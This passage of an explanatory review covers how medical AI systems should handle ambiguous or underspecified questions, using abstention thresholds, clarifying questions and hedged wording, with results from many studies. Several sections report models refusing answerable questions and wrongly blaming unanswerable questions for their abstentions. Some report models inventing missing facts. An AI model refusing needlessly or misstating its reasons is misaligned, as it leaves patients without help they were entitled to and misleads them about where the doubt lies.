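*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) distinguishes ambiguous requests from underspecified ones. An ambiguous request has more than one meaning, as when "collapsed lung" could refer to a pneumothorax or to atelectasis. An underspecified request is clear but leaves out a fact the answer depends on, as when a patient doesn't say how a headache began. Missing facts are harder to notice because nothing in the request shows that they are missing.

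Asking a question repeatedly often fails to reveal that it is ambiguous. In *Mind the Ambiguity*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether semantic entropy, which measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning, could tell vague medical questions from clear ones. Its AUROC was between 0.45 and 0.62 for four small models on three sets of questions, often close to chance. One likely reason is that a model makes the same assumption each time. Rewording a question can also hide an ambiguity if the model rewriting it picks one meaning.

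*Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) takes a more direct approach, in which a model writes several clarifications of the question, each adding a detail that the user might have meant. For "Who is the president of this country?", one clarification specifies the US, and others name other countries. The system then answers each clarified version several times and compares the results. The calculation is the same as the earlier one, with clarifications in place of rewordings, so B now measures how much the answer depends on the missing detail. Unlike a rewording, a clarification is supposed to change the question's meaning.

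The comparison also helps to choose a remedy. If the model answers each clarified question consistently but its answer depends on the clarification, the system should ask the user which clarification applies. If the answers to the same clarified question still vary, the model probably lacks knowledge, and looking up evidence is more likely to help.

Hou and colleagues tested this on general questions with GPT-3.5. With clarifications written by GPT-4, B separated ambiguous questions from clear ones with an AUROC of 0.717, against 0.549 for semantic entropy. With the clarifications supplied in the test set, the AUROC rose to 0.898, so the hard part is thinking of the right details to clarify. In medicine, guidelines could help because they often list the facts that change a recommendation.

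Asking the user a question cannot fix every failed request. In *EARS*, Xie, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied an assistant that answers online merchants' questions about their own shops. They trained parts of the assistant to report why they could not complete a request: ambiguity, missing information, a task beyond their abilities or a request meant for another part of the system. The share of acceptable responses rose from 68.5% to 78.9%. A medical chatbot could use similar categories to decide whether to ask a question, such as when the pain started, or refer the patient to someone who can feel their abdomen.

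Once a system has several possible questions, it can estimate which would help most. *MedClarify* (2026), a system for diagnosis, lists the possible diagnoses and looks for the follow-up question that should reduce the uncertainty among them most. The standard calculation is

$$\text{gain}(q) = H(D) - \sum_a P(a)\,H(D \mid a)$$

where D is the diagnosis, H is entropy and a runs over the possible replies to question q. A question has a high gain if each likely reply would leave only one or two plausible diagnoses.

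When a patient is deciding what to do, it may be better to apply the formula to the advice than to the diagnosis. Asking whether a mild headache throbs might help tell migraine from tension headache, but the advice could be the same for both. Learning that the headache began suddenly, however, could change the advice from rest to an emergency visit. The system can stop asking when no further answer would change the advice. According to *When to Stop Asking* (2026), few studies of incomplete questions test whether models can recognize that point.

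### Whether asking helps

Prompting a model to ask questions can make its answers less accurate. *MediQ* (Li, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) turned two sets of medical cases into conversations. The model began with only the patient's age, sex and main complaint, and a program playing the patient answered its questions from the full record. GPT-4 and the other models never asked for more information unless the prompt gave them that option. When they had the option, their accuracy fell by 11.3% compared with answering immediately from the same limited information.

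The models did better with a separate step for judging whether they had enough information to answer. In this step, a model could write out its reasons, rate its confidence, and repeat the rating several times to get an average. Such methods improved accuracy by 22.3%, though a gap of 10.3% remained between these conversations and cases where the model had the whole record from the start. Repeating the rating helped the models decide when to ask a question, though repetition can't supply the missing fact.

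Liu and colleagues measured how much a good clarification from the user could improve accuracy. They had GPT-4o make clear exam questions vague, often by removing clinical details, and trained a small classifier to recognise vague questions from a model's internal signals. Whenever the classifier flagged a question, they replaced it with the original, as if the user had clarified it. Accuracy rose by an average of 9.5 percentage points. The gain would probably be smaller with real users, who may not know the missing fact or may leave it out again. Every question in this part of the test was vague, so a system that always asked for clarification would have done about as well.

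The classifier detects that information is missing but doesn't identify what. In Liu and colleagues' example, a user asks how to treat an itchy rash, and the system requests their age, the duration, other symptoms, medical history, medications and recent exposures in one message. The useful fact is that the rash appeared after the user tried a new scented lotion. Asking only whether the user had put anything new on their skin would have revealed this with less effort.

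Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, tested newer models on 50 simulated patients. They revealed 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the evidence on each patient, making 200 situations, and had the models choose between diagnosing, asking for one more fact and passing the case to a clinician. Qwen 3.8 27B, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra did not all choose the same action in 137 of the 200 situations. When the models had all the evidence but had not been told so, Qwen asked for more in half of the cases, compared with 6% for Gemini and 2% for GPT.

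Yang and Wu also tested whether the facts Qwen requested were useful. In 105 situations, they compared the fact it chose from a list with one picked at random. Qwen gave a diagnosis 67.6% of the time after the chosen fact and 57.1% after the random one, a difference that could be due to chance. The chosen facts did not reliably lead to more correct diagnoses. A developer who measured only how often a question leads to a firm answer could therefore mistake greater confidence in the model's answers for an improvement in accuracy.

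### A worked case: ibuprofen in pregnancy

Liu and colleagues give "Can I take ibuprofen for pain?" as an example of a question that leaves out too much. Even if the user adds that she is pregnant, the answer depends on how far along she is. The US Food and Drug Administration advises against ibuprofen and similar drugs from 20 weeks unless a clinician recommends them, because they can harm the baby's kidneys and reduce the fluid around the baby. Before 20 weeks, doctors usually suggest paracetamol first, and ibuprofen only on medical advice.

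The system gives the model four wordings of the question, three times each. In this hypothetical case, seven of the 12 answers say that an occasional dose of ibuprofen is acceptable if her doctor agrees, and five say to avoid it. Some answers seem to be based on an early pregnancy and others on a late one. Voting would result in the more permissive advice, which would be wrong for a woman at 33 weeks. Searching would turn up the 20-week limit, but not how far along she is.

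The limit does suggest what to ask. The system adds possible facts to the question, one at a time, and collects ten answers to each version:

| Fact added | Answers that say to avoid ibuprofen |
|---|---|
| Less than 20 weeks pregnant | 1 of 10 |
| 20 weeks pregnant or more | 10 of 10 |
| First pregnancy | 4 of 10 |
| Not the first pregnancy | 5 of 10 |

If the two replies to each question are equally likely, the uncertainty starts at 0.99 bits for both. Learning how far along the patient is in her pregnancy would remove 0.76 bits, while learning whether it is her first would remove 0.01 bits, which could easily be chance.

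The system should ask how many weeks pregnant the woman is, because the trimester alone might not be enough to answer the question. The second trimester runs from about week 14 to week 27, so it includes women on both sides of the limit.

She replies that she is 24 weeks pregnant. The system adds this to all four wordings and repeats the check, and all 12 answers are now to avoid ibuprofen. It tells her to avoid ibuprofen, explains why, and suggests asking her midwife or pharmacist about paracetamol.

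The system could also have skipped the question and given both answers, one for each side of the 20-week limit. Chen and colleagues list this as an alternative to asking. It works well here because there are only two answers and most pregnant women know roughly how many weeks pregnant they are. It would work less well for a headache, where the advice may depend on several facts and the patient would have to work out alone which advice applies.

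## Choosing to answer, hedge or withhold

A search may find nothing useful, and the patient may not know the fact that would settle the question. If the answer still changes with the wording, the system has to give it, hedge it, withhold it or refer the user to someone else. That choice depends on both how much the answers disagree and how much harm each mistake would do.

### Chow's rule

Suppose a right answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs W and withholding costs A. If an answer has probability p of being right, giving it costs (1 − p)W on average, while withholding it costs A whatever p is. Answering is therefore cheaper when (1 − p)W is less than A, which means

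$$p > 1-\frac{A}{W}$$

This is Chow's rule. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) credits Chow's papers of 1957 and 1970 with first letting a program decline to classify a case in exchange for a penalty. If the penalty is 1 for withholding and 20 for a wrong answer, the threshold for answering is 1 − 1/20, or 95%. If the penalty for withholding is 5, perhaps because the user can't easily reach a doctor, the threshold falls to 75%.

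Answers that flip when a question is reworded rarely meet the confidence threshold for answering. If two equally accurate wordings of a yes-or-no question get opposite answers, each answer has a 50% chance of being right. Chow's rule then allows an answer only if withholding it would do more than half as much harm as an error.

The threshold also depends on whether a right answer earns credit. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, value a right answer at +1, a wrong one at −L and a needless refusal at −C, and derive the rule

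$$p \ge \frac{L-C}{1+L}$$

L and C are still 20 and 1, but withholding now also gives up the benefit of a right answer, so the threshold is 19/21, or about 90%.

Both rules need a well-calibrated probability. *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (2026) applies Chow's rule to programs that query clinical databases, and calibrates the probability first for this reason. Suppose a system treats 95% agreement as a 95% chance of being right, when such answers are right 65% of the time. If it answers 100 such questions, it makes 35 errors and incurs a total penalty of 700, whereas withholding every answer would incur a penalty of 100.

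A weak confidence score can also make the rule useless. In *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026), a fixed break-even threshold prevented costly mistakes in seven tests of language models, but only by passing every support ticket to a person.

### Why withholding is wrong in an emergency

The simple form of Chow's rule treats all wrong answers as equally bad, but telling a patient with a brain haemorrhage to rest is far worse than sending a patient with a migraine to hospital. Doctors have a separate rule for such unequal errors, the treatment threshold, which *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* traces to a 1975 paper by Pauker and Kassirer. The article extends the idea to other decisions, including referral to a higher level of care.

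Let p now be the probability that the patient has an emergency. B is the benefit of sending a patient who has one, and H is the harm of sending a patient who doesn't. Sending the patient is better on average when pB is greater than (1 − p)H. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, give the resulting threshold as

$$p_t = \frac{1}{1+B/H}$$

If missing an emergency costs 50 times as much as a needless visit, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%.

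The next table gives the average penalty for three replies, with a needless visit scored as 1 and a missed emergency as 50. The averages are based on the assumption that half of the patients who get no advice go to hospital and half stay at home.

| Chance of an emergency | "Rest at home" | "Go now" | No advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| 3% | 1.50 | 0.97 | 1.24 |
| 10% | 5.00 | 0.90 | 2.95 |
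| 40% | 20.00 | 0.60 | 10.30 |

Withholding advice never has the lowest expected loss, because patients must still either go in for care or stay home. This holds whatever share of them go in. Withholding could be the best reply only if patients had information the system lacked, which made those with real emergencies more likely to go in.

Treating all errors as equally bad can lead to poor advice, as the 3% row shows. "This is not an emergency" would be right 97% of the time, which passes the 95% threshold, so a system using the simple form of Chow's rule would tell all of these patients to rest. At 10%, that answer would be right only 90% of the time, so the system would withhold it. "Go now" is the better advice in both cases.

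Suppose a system answers ten wordings of the same headache question, recommending rest nine times and hospital once. Before advising the patient to stay at home, it needs good evidence that the chance of an emergency is below 2%, and a nine-to-one majority provides none. Even if all ten answers were to rest, that might not be enough, because models can repeat the same error in every wording. A severe headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light needs urgent care regardless of how the answers split.

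Both rules choose the action with the lowest expected loss. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* describes Pauker and Kassirer's method in these terms. The threshold must therefore vary with the action. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* points out that clinicians may treat malaria even when it is not very likely, because it can kill quickly, but want near certainty before starting chemotherapy.

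The ratio of 50 is a value judgement. Djulbegovic and colleagues extend the original model with a term for how heavily a person weighs the harms of treatment. A patient who would lose a day's pay and need to find childcare might weigh a hospital visit five times as heavily. The ratio then falls to 10 and the threshold rises to 9%.

A threshold of 2% also sends many patients to hospital needlessly, about 49 for each one with an emergency among patients exactly at the threshold. If these extra visits crowded the department and delayed other patients, H should include that harm. Djulbegovic and colleagues add that doctors rarely use the model because its thresholds have seemed implausibly far from those they use in practice. Developers should therefore agree on the ratio with emergency clinicians and check how many patients the resulting threshold would send to hospital.

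### Where hedging fits

A hedge can reduce the harm of a wrong answer if it prompts the reader to check. When the answer is right, that check takes time the reader didn't need to spend. Whether hedging is worthwhile depends mostly on how well the reader can check.

Suppose again that a wrong answer costs 20 and withholding costs 1. A hedged answer costs 0.2 if it is right. If it is wrong, it costs 4 for a clinician who can look at the scan, and 14 for a patient who can only ring a pharmacist. These figures are invented, but they show how the single threshold of 95% becomes two:

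| Reader | Withhold below | Hedge between | Answer plainly above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 79% | 79% and 99% | 99% |
| Patient | 94% | 94% and 97% | 97% |

If a reader ignored the hedge, a wrong answer would still carry a penalty of 20 and hedging would never be the best choice. The table's wide range for clinicians is based on the assumption that they check the answer. Some will check less carefully than assumed, because the phrasing of a model's answer can sway the clinician who reviews it.

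Withholding an answer also affects the two readers differently. A radiologist who gets no answer reads the image herself, as she would have done anyway, while a patient may have nobody else to ask. That is a reason to give patients more answers, but patients are also less likely than radiologists to notice a wrong one, so neither reader should automatically get fewer answers. If the harm to a patient is scored as 5 for a withheld answer and 50 for an error, Chow's threshold is 90%.

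A doctor who is unsure whether to treat a patient can order a test instead of hedging. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) derived two thresholds for the probability of disease, one above which the doctor should order a test and a higher one above which the doctor should treat without testing. A clinical AI whose answer changes when the question is rephrased can likewise recommend an examination or a scan, if it is safe to wait for the result.

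In an emergency, the system should hedge about the diagnosis but not about the action. It can say that a headache may turn out to be a migraine and still tell the patient to go to hospital now. GPT-4o's reply to the first headache patient was firm about resting but vague about when to seek help.

### Making the decision

The thresholds fit into one procedure:

1. List the actions that the conflicting answers would lead to. If the action is always the same, recommend it, even if the diagnoses differ.
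2. If one of the actions is urgent, check it against the emergency threshold first. Unless good evidence puts the risk below that threshold, recommend the urgent action at once.
3. Otherwise, estimate how often answers with this much agreement have been right on similar questions.
4. Compare that figure with the thresholds for this kind of reader.
5. If the system withholds, say who can answer the question and how soon the user should ask.

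In the earlier X-ray example, the model answered that there was a pleural effusion 12 times out of 20. Suppose the clinician reports that the patient is stable, so the second step doesn't apply. Suppose also that answers with this split have been right 60% of the time. Because that is well below 79%, the system should withhold its yes or no and suggest that a radiologist read the X-ray or that the clinician look for fluid with ultrasound. If the patient were struggling to breathe, the system should advise getting urgent help without waiting to settle what the X-ray shows.

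The procedure can fail at the third step if the similar questions are not similar enough. For example, a developer might take a figure for all questions about medical images and apply it to questions about abnormalities, which are much harder.

### Telling the model the threshold

It would be simpler to state the consequences of answering and abstaining in the prompt and let the model decide. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested this on general-knowledge questions with 12 versions of four small open models. Moon instructed them to abstain if their chance of being right was below a stated threshold. At a threshold of 75%, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. When Moon added an instruction to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", the rate rose to 91%.

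With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have produced many more abstentions, but the rate fell by 0.8 percentage points. Without the line, it fell by 5.5 points. Moon also gave the models the probability that an answer was right, so they only had to compare two numbers, but they still barely responded to the threshold. The models seem to have reacted much more to being offered the option to abstain than to the rule for using it.

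Larger models may follow a threshold somewhat better. Moon cites work by Kumaran and colleagues in which large models abstained more as the threshold rose, though GPT-4o still abstained on 47% of questions when the threshold was only 10%. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found instead that models abstained too rarely, answering almost every question even when the stated penalty for errors made it best to abstain on many of them. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) also found that leading models largely ignored penalties stated in the prompt.

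A separate program can instead compare the calibrated probability with the threshold, so raising the threshold can never lead to more answers. But the program still depends on the calibration. When Moon calibrated the probabilities on one set of trivia questions and applied that calibration to another, the program did worse at a threshold of 75% than giving the models the option to answer "I abstain".

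### Withholding also depends on the wording

When a model decides for itself whether to withhold an answer, that decision can be as sensitive to wording as its answers are. *CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on three sets of multiple-choice medical questions. It replaced the right answer in each question with "None of the above", "I don't know" or "I need assistance". The replacement was always the safe choice because every remaining medical answer was wrong.

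The hardest set came from the *Journal of the American Medical Association*'s clinical challenges, which ask what the doctor should do next. Each question had three wrong answers and a fourth option. GPT-5.2 chose the fourth option in just over 50% of cases when it was "None of the above", 25% when it was "I don't know" and 20% when it was "I need assistance". Choosing at random would give 25%.

The three phrases differ in meaning. "None of the above" means that every listed answer is wrong, while "I don't know" describes the model's knowledge. In at least a quarter of cases, GPT-5.2 rejected all three wrong answers when it could say "None of the above", but accepted one of them when the alternative was "I don't know". A false belief in one of the answers can't explain this difference, because it would have given the model no reason to choose either phrase. This behavior is dangerous in medicine,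 where admitting ignorance is often the most useful thing a system can do.

Guo and colleagues also offered both phrases together, telling the models to choose "I don't know" if they were not sure enough to rule out every answer. GPT-5.2 chose that option less than 1% of the time. Including it raised the share of wrong answers by 3 percentage points on the journal cases but lowered it by 2 points on US exam questions.

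In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) compared how a model's uncertainty changes when it is given the option to abstain and when a key fact is removed from the question. Their test, MedAbstain, presents each medical exam question in four versions, with and without the fact and with and without the option to abstain. They measured uncertainty by how many answer options a model had to shortlist to include the right one 90% of the time. Adding the option to abstain generally lengthened the shortlist more than removing the fact did.

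Part of this effect is an artefact, because abstention counts as an extra option. GPT-4o-mini's average shortlist grew by exactly one option, from 5.71 to 6.71, as it would if the model already included every option. For Llama-3.1-8B, removing the fact had the larger effect.

On one of the two question sets, with step-by-step reasoning, Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 56% of complete questions and 66% of those with a fact missing, so most of its abstentions had little to do with the missing fact. GPT-4.1 never abstained on either version, though its accuracy fell from 82% to 65% when the fact was missing. The prompt's instruction to make a best effort to select the correct answer may have discouraged abstention.

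Human reviewers judged that a clinician would have abstained on 38 of 49 questions from which a fact had been removed. The Qwen models they checked abstained on only five of those 38, and on two of the other 11. The models were usually right when they abstained, but they missed 87% of the cases in which reviewers thought a clinician would have abstained.

Models can also decline questions they could have answered. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave three models logic questions with the options "True" and "False". When "Unknown" was added as an option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time, although every question had a definite answer. They chose "Cerulean", a shade of blue, almost as often when that was the added option. One model wrote that it would use the word as "a placeholder for uncertainty".

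When Ling and colleagues removed the extra option and asked the declined questions again, the models got about 66% right. That is better than the 50% expected from guessing, but it doesn't show that declining was a mistake. By Chow's rule, a 66% chance of being right justifies withholding whenever an error is more than about three times as harmful as an abstention, as many medical errors are. More troublingly, the models attributed at least 94.6% of these abstentions to the question being unanswerable, so a system shouldn't pass such an explanation on to a patient.

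The effect was small on medical exam questions with four options, where the models chose "Unknown" only 0.6 to 2.5% of the time. Yes-or-no medical questions, such as whether an X-ray shows an effusion, are more like true-or-false questions, but Ling and colleagues did not test them.

Training models to reason can make them less likely to withhold an answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, including one that asks what dose of a drug to give a dog without stating its weight. Two models trained for reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from, often because they invented the missing fact. On the medical questions, models hardly ever abstained when they should have.

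Newer models are better at refusing unanswerable questions, but reasoning still makes them refuse fewer. Lei and colleagues tested 20 newer models on questions from AbstentionBench, with a hint about refusing in the prompt, and the models refused between 59% and 92% of the questions. When GPT-5.6 Luna used its highest reasoning setting, its accuracy on answerable questions rose from 61% to 77%, but its refusals of unanswerable ones fell from 79% to 63%.

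Kirichenko and colleagues found that a prompt describing when to abstain helped. But the same prompt can be too strong for one task and too weak for another. *Twin Worlds* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested an abstention prompt on GPT-5.1. On a set of fact-checking questions, abstentions rose from 32% to 84% and accuracy fell from 63% to 40%. On another set, where the model should always have abstained, abstentions rose only from 5% to 39%.

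### The case against frequent withholding

Chow's rule can deprive many people of good answers. Suppose 100 patients ask questions on which the system has a 90% chance of being right. With a threshold of 95%, it answers none of them, so 90 patients miss a right answer in order to spare ten a wrong one. Under the stated penalties of 20 for a wrong answer and 1 for a withheld one, this is still the better policy, because withholding all 100 answers gives a total penalty of 100, compared with 200 for giving them. Anyone who finds this result absurd probably thinks the penalty for withholding should be higher than 1.

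Withholding an answer can harm patients. A patient who gets no answer may wait days for an appointment, and a treatable condition can get worse in that time. Someone without a doctor may get no help at all. Withholding could also affect some people more than others, because typing errors and informal language change some models' advice. If people who write that way get unstable answers more often, a system that withholds unstable answers will turn them away more often.

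Users can also get round a refusal by asking again. If a system withholds on 70% of the wordings of a disputed question, a user who tries four wordings has about a 76% chance of getting an answer:

$$1-0.7^4 = 0.76$$

That answer is no more reliable than before, but the user won't see the disagreement behind it. The refusal has then delayed the user without preventing the error.

The last problem is partly avoidable. A system that tests several wordings of its own before it decides should reach much the same decision whichever one the user typed. It can also keep that decision throughout the conversation unless the user adds a new fact. Neither measure stops the user from going to another chatbot, so the refusal should explain that the answer changed with the wording, which gives the user less reason to trust the next confident reply.

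Objections about delay and lack of access are harder to answer. They are reasons to weigh the harm of withholding an answer properly, but they don't justify giving unreliable ones. A wrong answer can also delay care, for example if the AI tells a patient with a haemorrhage to rest. Patients without a doctor have nobody to catch the mistake.

Current models differ widely in how they make this tradeoff. Half of the questions in Lei and colleagues' test were answerable. Their figures imply that Gemini 3.6 Flash refused about 23% of the answerable questions and 92% of the unanswerable ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused about 3% and 62%. Gemini scored higher overall, even though a needless refusal lost twice as many points as a right answer gained. The questions came from many fields, so the result doesn't settle which model would serve patients better, but it shows that a fairly high rate of needless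 refusals can be worth accepting if the model also refuses more of the unanswerable questions.

A system can also limit what the user loses by withholding only the part of the answer that changes with the wording. If it reports a normal-sized heart on an X-ray however the question is phrased, but changes its answer on whether there is an effusion, the clinician can have the first finding at once and wait for a radiologist on the second. A patient who asks about a new tablet can learn which side effects need urgent care, even if the system can't settle whether to take it with food.

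## Telling patients and clinicians that an answer is unstable

A user who gets a hedged or withheld answer needs to know what is in doubt and what to do about it. When the answer is unstable, a useful report has four parts:

1. The answer, or each of the competing answers.
2. How the answers split, such as 12 yes and 8 no.
3. What the split turns on, if the system can tell. It may be a term in the question or a missing fact.
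4. What to do next, including who can settle the question and how soon to ask them.

In an emergency, the fourth part comes first and the rest can wait, because a patient who should go to hospital now doesn't need to know how the answers split.

If a clinical AI answers "yes" in 12 of 20 rephrasings of a question about whether a patient has fluid, it should report a 60% chance of fluid only if there is data showing how often answers with a similar split have been right. The 12 of 20 measures how consistently the system answers, and agreement often overstates accuracy.

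### Where the doubt comes from

"I'm not sure" could mean that the model is unreliable on this question, that nobody knows the answer, or that the question is unclear. The user should do something different in each case.

| Source of the doubt | How the system can recognise it | What it could tell the user |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Answers vary although the question is clear and complete | "My answer changed when I reworded your question, so I may be wrong. A radiologist can check the image." |
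| The evidence | Every wording gets the reply that the trials conflict | "The trials disagree about whether this treatment helps." |
| An ambiguous question | Each meaning gets its own consistent answer | "By 'collapsed lung', do you mean air around the lung, or a part of the lung that has deflated?" |
| A missing fact | The answer changes when the system adds the fact | "This depends on how many weeks pregnant you are." |

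Missing facts are common in practice. *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis* cites a survey in which 13.6% of US primary care consultations lacked some clinical information.

In the second row, the model reports conflicting trials however the user phrases the question. Its answer is stable, so it doesn't need to warn the user about its own reliability. Saying "I'm not sure" would wrongly suggest that a better system could give a definite answer.

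The opposite mistake, attributing the model's own uncertainty to the evidence, is more dangerous because a patient may stop looking for an answer that any radiologist could give. Models tend to make this mistake. In Ling and colleagues' tests, the reason they gave for abstaining was nearly always that the question was unanswerable, although every question had an answer.

### Whether a model's words match its answers

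It would be convenient if a model could simply hedge when its answers vary. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, tested this by comparing two numbers. Decisiveness is the probability that a reader would give the answer, judging only by how the model phrased it. Confidence is the share of 20 further answers to the same question that don't contradict it. For a reply that makes one claim,

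$$\text{faithfulness} = 1 - |\text{decisiveness} - \text{confidence}|$$

Suppose 8 of the 20 further answers contradict a "yes", so confidence is 0.6. A flat "yes" has a decisiveness of about 1 and scores 0.6. "Probably yes", which readers might take to mean 70%, scores 0.9.

Yona and colleagues tested two GPT models and three Gemini models on general factual questions, scoring how well each model's hedging matched the variation in its answers. The score gave every level of confidence equal weight, so a model that always sounded certain would get 0.5. With an ordinary prompt, the models never hedged and scored between 0.52 and 0.57. Telling the models to hedge when uncertain raised Gemini Ultra to 0.70 on one set of questions, but adding worked examples brought it back down to 0.53. Most of the other scores stayed below 0.6. The models hedged more when told to, but their hedges had little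 to do with which answers varied.

These models are old, and newer ones may hedge better. But the measure, like semantic entropy, doesn't detect when an answer depends on the question's wording, because all 20 further answers respond to the same wording. In the earlier X-ray example, an unhedged "yes" to "Can you see fluid around the lung?" would get a perfect score.

Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025), in *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, set models the harder task of summarising all the answers they might give and how likely each one was. To score a summary, the researchers took a fresh answer from the model and hid one word. A second model guessed the word twice, once after reading the summary and once after reading 50 sampled answers. If the summary contains the same information as the samples, the two sets of guesses should match. The score, called SelfReflect, is the distance between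 them, so lower is better. The table gives scores for four of the 20 models, multiplied by 1,000.

| Model | One plain answer | Summary without sampling | Summary of ten sampled answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 91 | 94 | 85 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94 | 98 | 89 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 113 | 97 |
| QwQ-32B (a reasoning model) | 96 | 105 | 91 |

Without sampling, the summaries were usually no better than a single plain answer, and often worse. Reasoning about the possibilities first didn't help. When Qwen2.5-72B reasoned this way, it listed several possible answers on 36% of questions even though its sampled answers all agreed. Models did much better when they summarised 10 or 20 of their own sampled answers.

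A system should test several wordings of the question before it reports whether the answer is stable, and it should write the report from the results. A model that has answered only once has no record of how it would have answered other wordings, so it has no basis for reporting that its answer is stable. Even after a check, the report should claim only what was tested. "I got the same answer to four wordings" is accurate, but "my answer doesn't depend on the wording" goes too far, because a fifth wording might change it. Having a program insert the counts is also safer than letting the model write them from memory.

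A model's stated confidence is no substitute for checking whether its answer changes when the question is rephrased. Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, had six models answer 2,000 medical exam questions and rate their certainty from 0 to 100. The average gap between stated confidence and accuracy ranged from 6 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to about 13 for GPT-4o. The best models did fairly well, but the gap also varied by subject, from about 4 points in dermatology to 14 in social and preventive medicine, so a rating of 90% is less reliable in some specialties than in others. The ratings also came from only one wording of each question, so the study did not test whether they identify answers that change with rephrasing.

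### Choosing the hedge to fit the measurement

Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, developed a way to turn a measured confidence into words:

1. Estimate the confidence in an answer, for example from the agreement among 20 sampled answers.
2. Correct it, using questions whose right answers are known.
3. Look up hedging phrases that readers take to mean about the corrected figure.
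4. Have a language model rewrite the answer with those phrases.

The second step uses the formula

$$\mu' = \sigma\big(w\,\text{logit}(\mu) + b\big)$$

where μ is the original confidence, μ′ is the corrected one, logit(μ) is the logarithm of the odds μ/(1 − μ), and σ turns log odds back into a probability. The system learns w and b from the known answers. If w is 0.3 and b is −0.26, 95% agreement becomes a confidence of about 65%, and 60% agreement becomes about 47%. An answer that would have come with "almost certainly" now comes with "probably".

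Across five open models and three sets of general questions, the method cut the average mismatch between expressed confidence and accuracy by 45 to 59% when it used agreement as its signal. It still cut the mismatch by 30 to 62% when the correction came from a different set of questions. However, language models judged how confident each reply sounded. Yeh and colleagues checked these judgments against human ratings but did not test whether people made better decisions.

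Even a well-chosen "probably" conveys only how much doubt there is, so a clinician who reads it won't learn that the AI answered yes when the question used one term and no when it used another.

### How readers respond to doubt

According to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, clinicians should rely on models selectively, neither trusting them fully nor rejecting them out of habit. By that standard, a warning works if it makes people drop wrong answers and keep right ones.

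Without help, readers are poor at judging whether a model's answer is right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 US adults to judge how likely models' answers to questions on general subjects were to be right. Participants saw only the models' written explanations. The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.78, compared with 0.59 to 0.60 for people who read the ordinary explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones, which is a good reason to be brief when telling readers that an answer is unstable.

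Participants responded sensibly to "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" and "I am sure". Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the judgements where the phrase happened to match the model's internal confidence, to simulate a system whose hedges reflect that confidence. In that subset, participants' confidence was closer to the model's real accuracy, and they were better at spotting errors.

But their own answers were no more accurate. Most participants knew too little about the subjects to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. When they overrode the model on multiple-choice questions, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. A patient who learns only that an answer is doubtful is in much the same position, so the warning needs to include a next step.

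In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 US adults eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them check by following links or searching the web. Most participants also saw answers from an AI search engine that was wrong on half of the questions. For two groups, half of these answers began with a hedge.

| Group | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
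| AI with "I'm not sure, but..." | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with "It's not clear, but..." | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

The first-person hedge reduced agreement with the AI and raised accuracy. The impersonal hedge appeared to do the same, but its effects could be due to chance. People without AI still did best, partly because the AI was so often wrong.

The researchers placed the hedges at random, so readers couldn't use them to tell which answers were wrong. The hedges still helped because almost any extra caution helps when half the answers are wrong. In the first-person group, a hedge lowered accuracy by 3.0 points when the AI was right and raised it by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong. If those effects held elsewhere, random hedges would make people less accurate once the AI was right more than about 74% of the time, or about 57% for impersonal hedges. These are rough estimates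 from an exploratory analysis, but they show why hedges have to be based on a measurement.

The two phrasings also gave readers different ideas about the source of the doubt. Asked why the AI had hedged, 20.7% of the first-person group mentioned the AI's own limitations, compared with 7.4% of the impersonal group. The impersonal group more often cited conflicting information or a hard question. A system can therefore use "I" when the doubt is about the model and a phrase like "the trials disagree" when it is about the evidence.

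Small differences in phrasing can greatly change how much people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on answers that began with various phrases: 92% of the time for "I'm completely sure it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's". Yet participants in the study by Kim, Liao and colleagues agreed with 73% of the answers that began "I'm not sure, but". One likely reason is that a full explanation with links followed the hedge and made the answer persuasive again.

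### Where to put the warning

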